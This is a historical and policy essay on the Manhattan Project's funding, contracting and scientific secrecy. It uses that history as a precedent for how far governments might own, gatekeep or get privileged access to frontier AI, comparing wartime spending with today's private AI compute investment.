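# The Manhattan Project as a precedent for state control of advanced AI

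## From the discovery of fission to the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, formally the Manhattan Engineer District, was the US Army programme that built the first atomic bombs. It began in 1942, with British and Canadian help, when the basic physics had been in open journals for more than three years. By 1946 the technology belonged to the American government, which shared the work only with the firms and universities it hired. People asking who will control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) so often bring up the project because published science became state property. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recommended reading the history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", not as a map.

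### Fission, uranium and plutonium

Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus. When a neutron, one of the particles that make up nuclei, hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can break into two pieces of roughly equal size. Together the pieces weigh a little less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass is released as energy. A single fission releases far too little energy to matter, but it also releases neutrons, usually two, which can split other nuclei and release more neutrons in a chain reaction. To spread from one nucleus to a useful share of a lump of uranium, the reaction must grow by more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to Ord. If every fission causes two more, it takes only 67 doublings to pass 10^20.

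Gosling explains in *The Manhattan Project* (2010), the US Department of Energy's official history, that natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of one element that differ slightly in weight. More than 99% of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. The useful isotope, uranium-235, makes up 0.7%. The two behave identically in chemical reactions, so engineers cannot separate them chemically and have to sort them by their slight difference in weight, repeatedly and on an enormous scale.

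Plutonium offered an alternative to uranium-235. Inside a reactor, some of the plentiful uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into this man-made element, which American chemists identified in early 1941. Plutonium can also sustain a chain reaction, and chemists can separate it from uranium because it is a different element. Uranium-235 and plutonium are called fissile materials because they can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. However good its physicists are, a country needs at least some kilograms of one or the other to build a bomb.

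### A field that universities opened

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, split uranium just before Christmas 1938 and had published their result by January 1939. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch what had happened to the nucleus. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr then brought the news to New York and announced it at a physics conference in Washington on 26 January.

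After that, the idea of a chain reaction was fairly easy to reach. Ord recounts that Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all thought of it within about a week. Joliot-Curie's group published in the journal *Nature* in March and April 1939, and the second article included a count of the neutrons that fission releases, which was high enough for a chain reaction. On 29 April *The New York Times* ran an article on the possibility of huge fission explosions, and German officials held a secret meeting on the subject the same day. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023), in *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, lists Germany, France, Russia, Japan, Britain and the United States as countries where scientists independently realized that a bomb might be possible. No government had a head start on the basic idea, and none could keep it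 to itself.

In the United States, the government was barely involved. The Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium* reports that scientists first asked the Army and the Navy for money and got none. By late 1939, laboratories at Berkeley, Columbia, Princeton and Minnesota were each investigating uranium on their own initiative, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Early Government Support* (2014). Private foundations paid for most of the research on isotope separation and chain reactions in 1939 and 1940.

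The approach that finally worked was a letter to President Roosevelt, which Leo Szilard helped Albert Einstein draft in August 1939. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, had thought of a neutron chain reaction as early as 1933 and was already pressing colleagues to keep quiet about it. Einstein wrote that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable, that he believed the German government was backing research in the area, and that Washington should do the same. Alexander Sachs, an economist Roosevelt listened to, took the letter to the White House on 11 October. Ten days later a new Advisory Committee on Uranium held its first meeting, chaired by Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards.

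Federal involvement began small. In February 1940, thirteen months after the discovery of fission was published, the government made its first payment, $6,000 to support Fermi and Szilard's chain-reaction experiments at Columbia.

The $6,000 reflected doubts that were reasonable at the time. Fermi himself thought a bomb unlikely in 1939. Physicists at Columbia and Minnesota did not establish until March 1940 that uranium-235 was the isotope that slow neutrons split, and nobody had enough of it to test whether it would work in an explosive. Still, in June 1940 the science administrator Vannevar Bush persuaded Roosevelt to create a National Defense Research Committee, which absorbed the uranium work. A year later Bush became director of the new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the civilian agency that paid for US wartime weapons research.

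Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences whether uranium would be useful during the war. Its reviewers answered in May 1941 that a bomb would not come before 1945. They were right, but their estimate did not help justify funding the work. A second review in July did not promise any immediate applications either.

### The MAUD report and Oliphant's visit

The reason to spend came from Britain, which was already at war. Frisch, by then a refugee there, and Rudolf Peierls had calculated that a fairly small amount of nearly pure uranium-235 would explode with enormous force. In spring 1940 the British government set up a group to look into it under the codename MAUD. (The name is not an acronym. As the Department of Energy explains in *The MAUD Report*, Bohr had sent Frisch a telegram with a message for one "Maud Ray Kent", which the recipients took for a cryptic reference to something atomic.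 She was the former governess of Bohr's children.)

In July, the M.A.U.D. Committee (1941) completed its report on using uranium for a bomb. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough, that existing aircraft could carry the weapon, and that it could be ready in about two years. These were specific plans from physicists whom Washington respected, and Gosling treats them as the turning point in the American effort.

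A better-known version of the story gives the credit to Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme. He flew to the United States in late August 1941, officially to discuss radar. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History in *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, his real purpose was to find out why the Americans had hardly replied to the papers the British had sent. Oliphant visited Briggs and discovered that this "inarticulate and unimpressive man" had put them in a safe without showing them to the rest of the Uranium Committee. Oliphant then went to Ernest Lawrence, who ran the leading American nuclear laboratory at Berkeley, and according to Ord the two of them championed a serious effort.

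Bush and his colleague James Conant, the president of Harvard, had received a draft of the MAUD report through their own London office in July, weeks before Oliphant arrived. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says Oliphant sent the report to Briggs around March, four months before the finished version existed, so at least some of the papers in Briggs's safe were probably earlier material. Oliphant seems to have persuaded the American scientists to take the matter seriously, but Bush, who could go to the President, already had the document he needed. Still, the one federal body responsible for the subject had left the British papers unread, which suggests how little attention the government was paying two and a half years after the discovery of fission.

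### The Army takes over

Bush met Roosevelt on 9 October 1941 and got permission to move fast, but only on research and development. In November, the members of a third Academy review estimated that a bomb would need between two and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and that separating it would cost $50 million to $100 million. Roosevelt sent his approval on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, in a handwritten note that began "V. B. OK".

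In May 1942 Bush's scientists had four candidate methods for making fissile material and could not tell which was best, so they recommended pursuing all four. This required factories, and Bush turned to the Army Corps of Engineers to build them. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August. Its first commander moved cautiously and put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted. On 17 September the Army gave overall command to Leslie Groves, an engineer officer whose previous jobs included building the Pentagon. Within two days Groves had moved to acquire the Tennessee site and secured the project a higher priority for scarce materials.

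On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team, now in Chicago, ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a stack of graphite and uranium under the stands of a sports field. The day before, Groves had told the chemical company DuPont to begin design and construction. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on 28 December. Gosling warns against treating this or any other single decision as the one that created the project, because each step followed from earlier commitments.

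The change in the scale of the American effort is clearer than the moment of decision. Ord divides the effort into a few months of no government commitment, three years of minor commitment up to late 1942, and three years of major commitment after that. The programme spent about $15 million in the minor phase and about $1.8 billion in the major one. Groves was appointed three years and eight months after the discovery of fission was published, and a working bomb followed in less than three years.

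Most of the work took place at three sites. Oak Ridge, on 59,000 acres of Tennessee, separated uranium-235. Hanford, on nearly half a million acres beside the Columbia River in Washington State, had the reactors that made plutonium and the plants that extracted it. Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos, on a remote mesa in New Mexico, designed the bombs, and the University of California supplied personnel under contract. According to Ord, Oak Ridge received 60% of the money, Hanford 20% and Los Alamos only 4%. In June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, close to one in every thousand Americans, but its entire cost equaled only nine days of US war spending.

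The Army tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. On 6 August an American bomber dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, and on 9 August another dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. By Gosling's figures, about 140,000 people had died in Hiroshima by the end of the year and 70,000 in Nagasaki by January 1946. Japan surrendered on 14 August. The United States was the only country with the weapon until the Soviet test of 1949.

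### AI models and the companies that hold them

An AI model is a program that acquires its abilities by training on large amounts of data, and a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Training produces a very long list of numbers called the model weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as the parameters that define how a model behaves. A thief would want the weights because anyone with a copy can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone may download these open-weight models. Other developers keep the weights on their own machines and let customers send in requests. Training and running a model both take computing power, or compute, which for frontier models comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres.

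Private companies build the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on a hand-picked list of notable models, not a full census. Of the 95 models on it from 2025, industry alone produced 87 and academia produced one. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese firm Alibaba produced the most. For 45 of the 95, outsiders get access through the developer's own service and do not receive the weights. Companies therefore already own the technology and decide who may use it. In 1942 there was no bomb industry for the US government to seize. It paid for the plants and owned what they produced from the start. A government that wanted frontier AI on the same terms would have to build a rival to the companies or nationalize them, taking ownership or direct command of the firms or their work.

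Barak points out another difference, that an atomic bomb is good only for destruction, while it is hard to name a goal that AI could not serve. Physicists could also estimate a bomb's size and power with pen and paper before anyone had built one, and Roosevelt's government committed to the project largely because of these estimates. Nobody can make comparable estimates for AI models several years ahead. Ord adds that the bomb was a product of total war, and he expects companies to play a larger part this time and competing national programmes a smaller one.

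State control of a technology can also stop well short of what happened to the bomb. It helps to separate three degrees of it:

- Ownership: the state owns the technology. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 a federal commission took over the government's monopoly on atomic research and development.
- Gatekeeping: someone else owns the technology, but the state decides who may have it. A chip maker that needs a government licence before it can ship to a foreign buyer is in this position.
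- Privileged access: the state merely gets the technology earlier, or in a fuller form, than others do. A company might let a government agency use a new model some weeks before the public.

A government can have any one of these without the others, and a forecast that "the state will take control of AI" could mean any of them. The question is whether states and their partners will hold advanced AI, to which of these degrees, and how much we can learn about this from the history of the bomb.

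## Government money and private contractors

The US government came to own the atomic bomb by paying for it. Before 1940, federal agencies gave little money to researchers outside the government, except in agriculture, so paying them to work on this scale was new. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) explains that earlier attempts at large-scale funding had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and taxpayers wanted to know what they were getting. The approach of war forced the two sides to settle this disagreement.

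At its first meeting, on 2 July 1940, Vannevar Bush's National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) decided to hire others to do its research, though it could have run its own. The committee had eight members and no other staff. It was in a hurry, and the people and equipment were already in universities and companies. Killian (1982), in *A Brief Analysis of University Research and Development Efforts*, calls the choice of universities revolutionary, because no American government had asked them to take on large weapons projects before.

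President Roosevelt funded the NDRC's first year with money he could spend at his own discretion. Congress began funding the work only after OSRD absorbed the NDRC in June 1941 and added a medical branch.

### From an idea to a contract

Project ideas could come from the NDRC's own scientists, the Army or Navy, or an allied government. A small section of civilian specialists turned each idea into a proposal with a plan of work, possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on proposals every week and sent them to Bush, who made the final decision. If a proposal was urgent, the section could take it straight to Bush and get immediate approval.

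Bush's first condition was that a project would help win the war. He therefore ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets, which he expected to matter only in later wars. Officers advised on what the services needed, but civilian scientists ran the sections and judged what was feasible. In medicine, the proposals came from laboratories instead. Panels of outside researchers graded them, and Bush approved the ones to fund.

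To find contractors, the NDRC spent the summer of 1940 surveying universities about their staff, facilities and current research. Its officials called the list "the Bible". They made a similar survey of industry after Pearl Harbor. They preferred institutions that needed the fewest new people and the least new equipment to start work, and they put speed and quality ahead of price. They went ahead with this approach even though they expected complaints that a few famous universities would get most of the money.

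Under these contracts, a contractor agreed to investigate a given problem and deliver a final report by a given date. The contracts stated the objective broadly and left the method to the researchers. One historian cited by Gross and Sampat describes them as "part contract and part grant", since the government was buying research and not a finished device. They ran for short periods, such as six months, with an informal understanding that good work would earn an extension. A review could take as little as a week. OSRD then sent a letter of intent, and contractors almost always started work after receiving it, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract.

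*Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy* (Azoulay, Gross and Sampat, 2025) describes how OSRD paid contractors under its "no-profit, no-loss" rule. Contractors claimed salaries, equipment and supplies by voucher. Overheads such as laboratory space and administrative staff were harder to claim, because nobody could say what share of a building belonged to one project. In 1942 Bush settled on flat rates for these. A university received an extra 50% of the salaries it paid on a contract, and a firm received an extra 100% because, unlike universities, firms paid taxes.

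These rates were guesses. OSRD had only a small staff of auditors, who concentrated on the largest contractors, and no accounting standard separated direct from indirect costs. James Killian, later the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called the correct rate a "metaphysical concept". When the auditors finished after the war, they found that 51% of the large contractors had received too much, and those contractors had to pay some of it back. Still, the system did what Bush needed. Some universities had been wary of federal money, and companies were taking their best people off their own products. Neither would have joined in such numbers at a loss. (Several companies refused to sign at first for a different reason, the terms on patents.)

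### What the money bought

Gross and Sampat compiled all of OSRD's contracts from the National Archives. Spending rose from $6.2 million in the year to mid-1941 to $142.5 million two years later. By mid-1946 the agency had spent more than $536 million on over 2,500 contracts. That is about $9 billion in 2022 dollars, and ten to a hundred times what the whole federal government had been investing in research before. OSRD managed these contracts with about 1,500 people at its peak.

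The money was concentrated in a few institutions and states. Ten universities received 61.5% of it, including 23.1% for MIT and 16.6% for the California Institute of Technology, while the top ten firms received 12.5%. Ten states accounted for nearly 94% of the NDRC's contract money. Talent was also concentrated. By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, OSRD's research had involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists, as ranked by a standard directory of scientists.

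The immediate results included nearly 8,000 inventions, 3,000 patents and 2,500 scientific articles. In companion studies, Gross and Sampat found that the spending had lasting effects on which technologies Americans invented, and where, and helped high-technology industries grow in particular places. Postwar agencies adopted parts of OSRD's contract rules on patents and overheads, and universities still negotiate overhead rates with the federal government. Praise for how OSRD ran day to day deserves more caution than the contract data, because much of it comes from people who had worked there. Gross and Sampat warn that these authors had policy aims of their own.

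OSRD wrote just over 100 fission contracts with nearly 50 contractors, worth $19 million in total. That was under 4% of OSRD's research spending and about 1% of the bomb's eventual cost. The government learned from this work which ways of making fissile material were worth building factories for. OSRD handed its fission contracts to the Army on 1 May 1943.

### DuPont and the other industrial contractors

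Groves kept OSRD's basic method of hiring existing institutions, but he needed companies that could build and run factories. For plutonium, he chose DuPont, which had made explosives since 1802. During the First World War, it had built and operated five explosives plants for the government, including one with a town for 30,000 workers.

DuPont did not want the job. According to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a Department of Energy history, Groves met company officials on 31 October 1942 and told them the outcome of the war might depend on their accepting. DuPont sent some of its best engineers to Chicago to examine the research for a week. They reported that regular production might begin in 1945 on favourable assumptions, but that the odds were poor. The chain reaction was far outside the company's experience, and technical staff were already scarce. Groves still issued a letter of intent on 1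 December.

The contract that later replaced the letter reimbursed DuPont's costs and added a fixed fee of one dollar. Critics had called the company one of the "merchants of death" after the First World War, and its managers wanted to avoid another accusation of profiteering. The government took all patent rights and in return agreed to cover any losses or liabilities, so DuPont risked its staff and reputation but not its capital. The company also insisted on complete control of the work. Groves liked that condition because it spared him from coordinating university physicists with industrial engineers, but it made the Chicago scientists subordinate and caused friction at first.

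DuPont worked on these terms for months before the paperwork was done. The B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* introduces a document from September 1943, about nine months after work began, in which the two sides set out what DuPont was building. The list included three reactors, a factory for uranium fuel and two huge chemical plants to extract plutonium. The construction camp could hold 51,000 people. According to Time's *How to Make a Buck*, the government did not pay DuPont the dollar until it wound up the contract, years after the war.

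The Army hired other companies on similar terms at Oak Ridge. Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak, operated the electromagnetic plant, where magnets separated the uranium isotopes. Union Carbide operated the gaseous diffusion plant, where uranium gas passed through thousands of fine barriers. The Army paid both companies their costs plus a fee. Tennessee Eastman's fee started at $22,500 a month, with a further payment for each bank of separators, and Union Carbide's started at $75,000 a month. These fees were small compared with the cost of the plants, which was around half a billion dollars each. When the Army took over, only two firms could make uranium metal in quantity. One of them, a small company, negotiated a fixed fee of 4% of its estimated costs.

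The government owned the land, the buildings, the machines and everything they produced, while the companies hired and managed the workers. Officials later called such sites government-owned and contractor-operated. Los Alamos worked in much the same way, with the University of California as the contractor. When the war ended, most universities shut down their secret projects or moved them off campus, but Killian notes that the University of California kept Los Alamos and later ran a second weapons laboratory at Livermore.

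The government owned the plants but did not have people who could run them. DuPont had designed and operated the Hanford reactors, and by 1945 it had experience that no other company had. It had said from the start that it would not stay in the weapons business. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement and promised to stay only until 31 October 1946. Groves called this "most unfortunate from the government's standpoint". The Secretary of War pleaded with the company's president, who politely declined, and General Electric took over Hanford.

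In 1950 the government went back to DuPont for a new generation of reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. The company asked for full responsibility for design, construction and early operation, and for a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required the project. It then accepted another one-dollar fee and ran the site until 1989. Even under full state ownership, with the government controlling secrecy and patents, a contractor with rare skills could set conditions and was free to leave.

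### The bill, and who in Congress saw it

Ord puts the cost of the American bomb programme at $1.83 billion up to the end of August 1945. The programme spent about half of that in 1944, when its spending peaked at 0.4% of US GDP. The breakdown by site runs to the end of 1945 because no accounts for the war months alone are that detailed. The dollar amounts below come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, and the percentages come from Ord.

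| Item | Cost, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, all plants | 1,188 | 60% |
| of which gaseous diffusion plant | 512 | 26% |
| of which electromagnetic plant | 478 | 24% |
| Hanford | 390 | 20% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Aircraft and crew training | 76 | 4% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

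The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on the blog Restricted Data that about 80% of the project's money went into plants for producing fissile material, although most accounts of the project focus on Los Alamos. All the scientific work, at Los Alamos and elsewhere, made up about 8%. About two thirds of the total was spent on construction and one third on operation. At the gaseous diffusion plant, construction accounted for 89% of the spending.

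Money is a poor measure of what the scientists contributed, as Ord points out. They were cheap to hire, but there were very few of them. The US government could raise the construction budget a hundredfold in three years because it could find more workers, steel and cash, but no government could have trained many more first-rate physicists before the war ended. The United States already had a large network of universities and had taken in many of the Jewish scientists who fled Hitler.

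Almost nobody in Congress knew what the money was for. The Army first used funds that Congress had already voted for general military purposes, and later placed its requests under ordinary headings such as "expediting production". In June 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator leading an investigation into waste in war spending, asked about the land at Hanford. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to leave the matter alone, and he did. By early 1944 the spending was too large to continue without help from Congress, so in February Stimson, Bush and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, told three leaders of the House of Representatives about the bomb. The three agreed to get the money through without debate. A few senators heard the same in June.

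Total war made it possible to hide the Manhattan Project's spending, since the whole programme cost no more than nine days of the war. A peacetime programme of the same relative size would be much harder to hide because it would cost more than a tenth of the present US defence budget.

### The same share of GDP spent on AI

Berg and Ho (2025) calculate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that the same share of the US economy in mid-2025, 0.4% of GDP, was about $122 billion a year. The Apollo programme pushed NASA's budget to a peak of about 0.8% of GDP, equivalent to $244 billion a year in the mid-2025 economy.

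Companies already spend more than either. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet and Meta reported combined capital spending of roughly $400 billion for 2025, more than three times the Manhattan Project's peak share. For 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta alone told investors in January and February to expect around $500 billion. These totals overstate what the companies spend on AI in the United States because they include some warehouses, offices and foreign data centres, but they would have to overstate it by a factor of three or more to change the comparison.

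Private companies also hold most of the computing power. Epoch AI, the research group that published Berg and Ho's estimate, has compiled a dataset of large AI supercomputers. Companies' share of the computing power in that dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in early 2025.

Berg and Ho asked what a national project could achieve if the government started it, pooled the private sector's computing resources and spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. They did not set out to predict or recommend such a project. They estimated that it could complete a training run of about 2×10^29 arithmetic operations by the end of 2027, some 10,000 times larger than the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. This would put the growth in computing power about two years ahead of schedule.

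Much of that gain would come from pooling existing AI hardware, and Groves had nothing comparable to pool in 1942. Berg and Ho extrapolated sales to American companies by Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, and found that hardware spending would average about $230 billion a year without a national project, close to the Apollo figure. Putting the existing hardware under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power as it would otherwise have, and would bring progress forward by about a year.

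The estimate may be too high. It assumes ample money and political support, and it leaves out the higher prices that such demand would cause. A war over Taiwan, one of the likelier triggers for a national project, would also reduce the supply of chips. Developers normally run a series of smaller experiments before a very large training run, and extra money does little to shorten them. These objections concern how much a state could speed up AI development. Even if they are right, a government spending at the Manhattan Project's rate would still be one large buyer among several.

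### A public programme with company partners

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, is the nearest thing to a declared successor. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It puts the Department of Energy in charge and directs it to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, into a single platform where researchers can train and use AI models for science.

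In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for the work and signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. That is about a quarter of one percent of the $122 billion needed to match spending in the Manhattan Project's peak year.

Bush would recognize parts of the arrangement, since the state sets the problems and outside organizations supply much of the expertise. But DuPont brought engineers to Hanford and built a plant that belonged to the government, whereas the AI companies bring to Genesis models and chips that they developed with their investors' money and still own. The government contributes laboratories and data, and gets help with research. Of the three degrees of state control, this is at most privileged access.

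A government that wanted more would be in a weaker bargaining position than Groves was, because investors have already paid for frontier AI and expect a return. The wartime terms of full reimbursement and protection from losses appealed to a firm that thought the project would probably fail and wanted to be out of it by 1946, but they would offer little to AI companies that hope to earn large profits from their technology for decades.

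Companies paid for most of OSRD's project to produce penicillin. By 1941 scientists knew that penicillin worked against infections, but nobody could produce enough of it. Bush's medical branch persuaded several reluctant drug companies to try. According to Gross and Sampat, it passed technical information between the firms, obtained waivers so that they could cooperate without breaking competition law, and helped them get scarce equipment. The companies funded the early production work themselves, partly out of patriotism and partly because they did not want to fall behind one another. Another wartime agency later contributed some funding for large-scale plants.

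While penicillin was scarce, the companies agreed to let OSRD organize the clinical testing. They gave OSRD their penicillin, free at first and later at cost, and OSRD distributed it to hospitals in exchange for detailed case reports. So for a time a government agency decided who got a technology that private firms owned and made, largely because the firms had consented. As output grew, the arrangement mattered less. By June 1945 the companies were producing nearly 650 billion units a month, the price of 100,000 units had dropped from $20 to under $1, and civilians could buy the drug.

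In the search for malaria drugs, companies were largely able to choose the terms on which they cooperated. OSRD wanted them to submit chemical compounds for testing, but many never signed a formal contract, perhaps because the standard terms would have given the government their patents. OSRD instead offered to keep their information confidential. Bush wanted the results shared more widely, but the scientist who led the programme sided with the firms, and the dispute continued throughout the war. The final survey covered compounds from more than 100 companies and institutions.

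## Withholding papers and patents

Contracts gave the US government the bomb plants and everything they produced, but not the physics, which anyone could read in a library. Physicists began trying to restrict access to it more than three years before the Army took over. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes Enrico Fermi's later remark that secrecy "was not started by generals, was not started by security officers" but by physicists, mostly Leo Szilard. Fermi knew this firsthand, having argued against secrecy for much of 1939 and 1940.

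### Szilard's appeals and the French refusal

*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses private papers and interviews to reconstruct early attempts to keep nuclear research secret. Szilard had patented his idea of a neutron chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought, correctly, that the versions of the chain reaction he then had in mind were unworkable, and they suspected that he was after money.

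After the discovery of fission, physicists did not yet know whether a splitting nucleus releases enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. Szilard asked Fermi to keep work on this secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning him that a cable proposing secrecy might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris that he was working on fission, but said nothing about secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

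Fermi's and Szilard's groups at Columbia had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then talked Fermi into asking the journal to hold the papers back.

At the end of March, Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record who had made each discovery first but delay printing, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists agreed to support the plan. In the United States, Weisskopf and his colleagues recruited the editor of the *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly every important American physics paper.

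Joliot-Curie refused in early April. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues doubted that everyone would stick to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting. They also wanted credit for their discoveries, because they would need it to raise money for nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb. And they thought the secret was already out. An American news service had reported in February that a Washington laboratory had seen neutrons from uranium. Those neutrons were a harmless side effect of fission, but a later release wrongly described the French result as a confirmation of the American one. (*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of 1945, blames a letter in the *Physical Review* instead.)

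George Pegram, the dean in charge at Columbia, then decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the American papers came out too. Szilard later recalled that the decision rested partly on a mistake. When a colleague discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew the Columbia results, he concluded that they had leaked, but Szilard had told the physicist about them in confidence.

On 22 April the French published their estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and physicists in Germany wrote separately to the education ministry and the war office.

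Weart thinks the pact came "within an inch of success". Even if it had succeeded, it would probably have gained only months, because fission itself was public knowledge and groups in Paris and New York had found the neutrons it releases within weeks of each other.

### The neptunium paper and Breit's committee

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard pressed the government's uranium committee to act, and suggested a fund to compensate young physicists for the papers they gave up. In April 1940 an admiral observing one of the committee's rare meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

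In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a long paper calculating that a reactor would probably work, and asked the journal not to print it. He also used the paper as leverage. In a letter that reached President Roosevelt, Einstein pointed out that the paper would appear unless someone held it back. Szilard then persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold his finished thesis.

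Two more important results followed that spring. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but this time Pegram took Szilard's side. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new element, plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Turner didn't realize he had described the easiest way to get material for a bomb, but he agreed to delay the paper.

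Another paper got through on 15 June 1940, when the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had made neptunium, which forms from uranium-238 and decays into plutonium, but had not connected their work with fission. Physicists who saw the connection, including some in Britain, protested the publication.

By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was setting up a system to catch such papers. He sat on a division of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, and that spring he proposed a committee to control what American journals published. The Council created one covering every field of possible military interest and put Breit in charge of its six-man subcommittee on uranium, which included Pegram and Lyman Briggs, the head of the government's own uranium committee. Journal editors sent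 in any paper they were unsure about. Breit mailed it to his members, then told the editor whether to print it. A limited number of researchers could still see the withheld papers, and Breit expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates.

No law required editors and leading scientists to cooperate, but they agreed to, and within a few weeks Breit had complete control over American publication on fission. Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. France was falling as the letters went out, which explains much of the change. Breit was also acting through an established scientific body, whereas the French had doubted the 1939 pact because no leading American was behind it.

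The discoverers of plutonium at Berkeley, led by Glenn Seaborg, submitted their letters to the *Physical Review* under this arrangement. According to Bernstein's *Secrets*, the journal printed their work in 1946 with a note that it had been "voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war".

### Compulsory secrecy and the press

*The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) describes how quickly the scientists' scheme gave way to the formal secrecy that Leslie Groves enforced in the Manhattan Project. Breit's arrangement still nominally existed in June 1945, but it had almost nothing to review because most American physicists were doing war work and had stopped writing papers.

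The government also needed newspapers to keep quiet. The US Office of Censorship, set up after Pearl Harbor, had little power over the domestic press and relied on a voluntary code. In June 1943 it sent editors and broadcasters a confidential request not to mention atomic energy, atom smashing, uranium and a list of other elements. Some of those elements had nothing to do with the bomb and were included so that uranium would not stand out. Most editors complied, though in March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* ran an article about a "forbidden city" in New Mexico and named Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge.

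Many of the scientists who accepted these rules saw them as temporary. On 4 February 1946 Oppenheimer, Lawrence and five others signed a statement recommending the release of withheld research. APS News (2024) calls it "a plea for transparency", but according to the statement, the Army also wanted to relax the wartime restrictions.

### Did the graphite secret mislead Germany?

The best-known argument for the physicists' silence concerns Fermi and Anderson's unpublished carbon measurement. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Germany reported that carbon absorbed too many neutrons to work as a moderator. The German programme turned instead to heavy water, a rare form of water, and never got enough of it. Weart argues that publishing Fermi and Anderson's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

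However, Ord reports that Soviet physicists measured graphite correctly and published the result in 1940 in the *Physical Review*, the journal Szilard was trying to keep such results out of. The information was therefore in the open literature, but Germany seems not to have noticed it. A paper by Fermi would have attracted more attention.

The historian Mark Walker, who studied the German project's records, raises a stronger objection. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities such as boron had spoiled the graphite measurements. German Army Ordnance knew this but still preferred heavy water, because it expected to get heavy water from Norway and thought sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much. If Walker is right, the Army would have learned little from Fermi's number.

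Germany had other problems. Its physicists mostly arranged their uranium in layers and did not try the more efficient lattice until February 1945. Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much because Germany was far behind for unrelated reasons. That seems about right. The graphite secret was worth keeping given what Szilard knew in 1940, but there is only weak evidence that it affected the outcome. The secrecy also hurt British scientists, who had made the same mistake about graphite and only learned of it later from the Americans.

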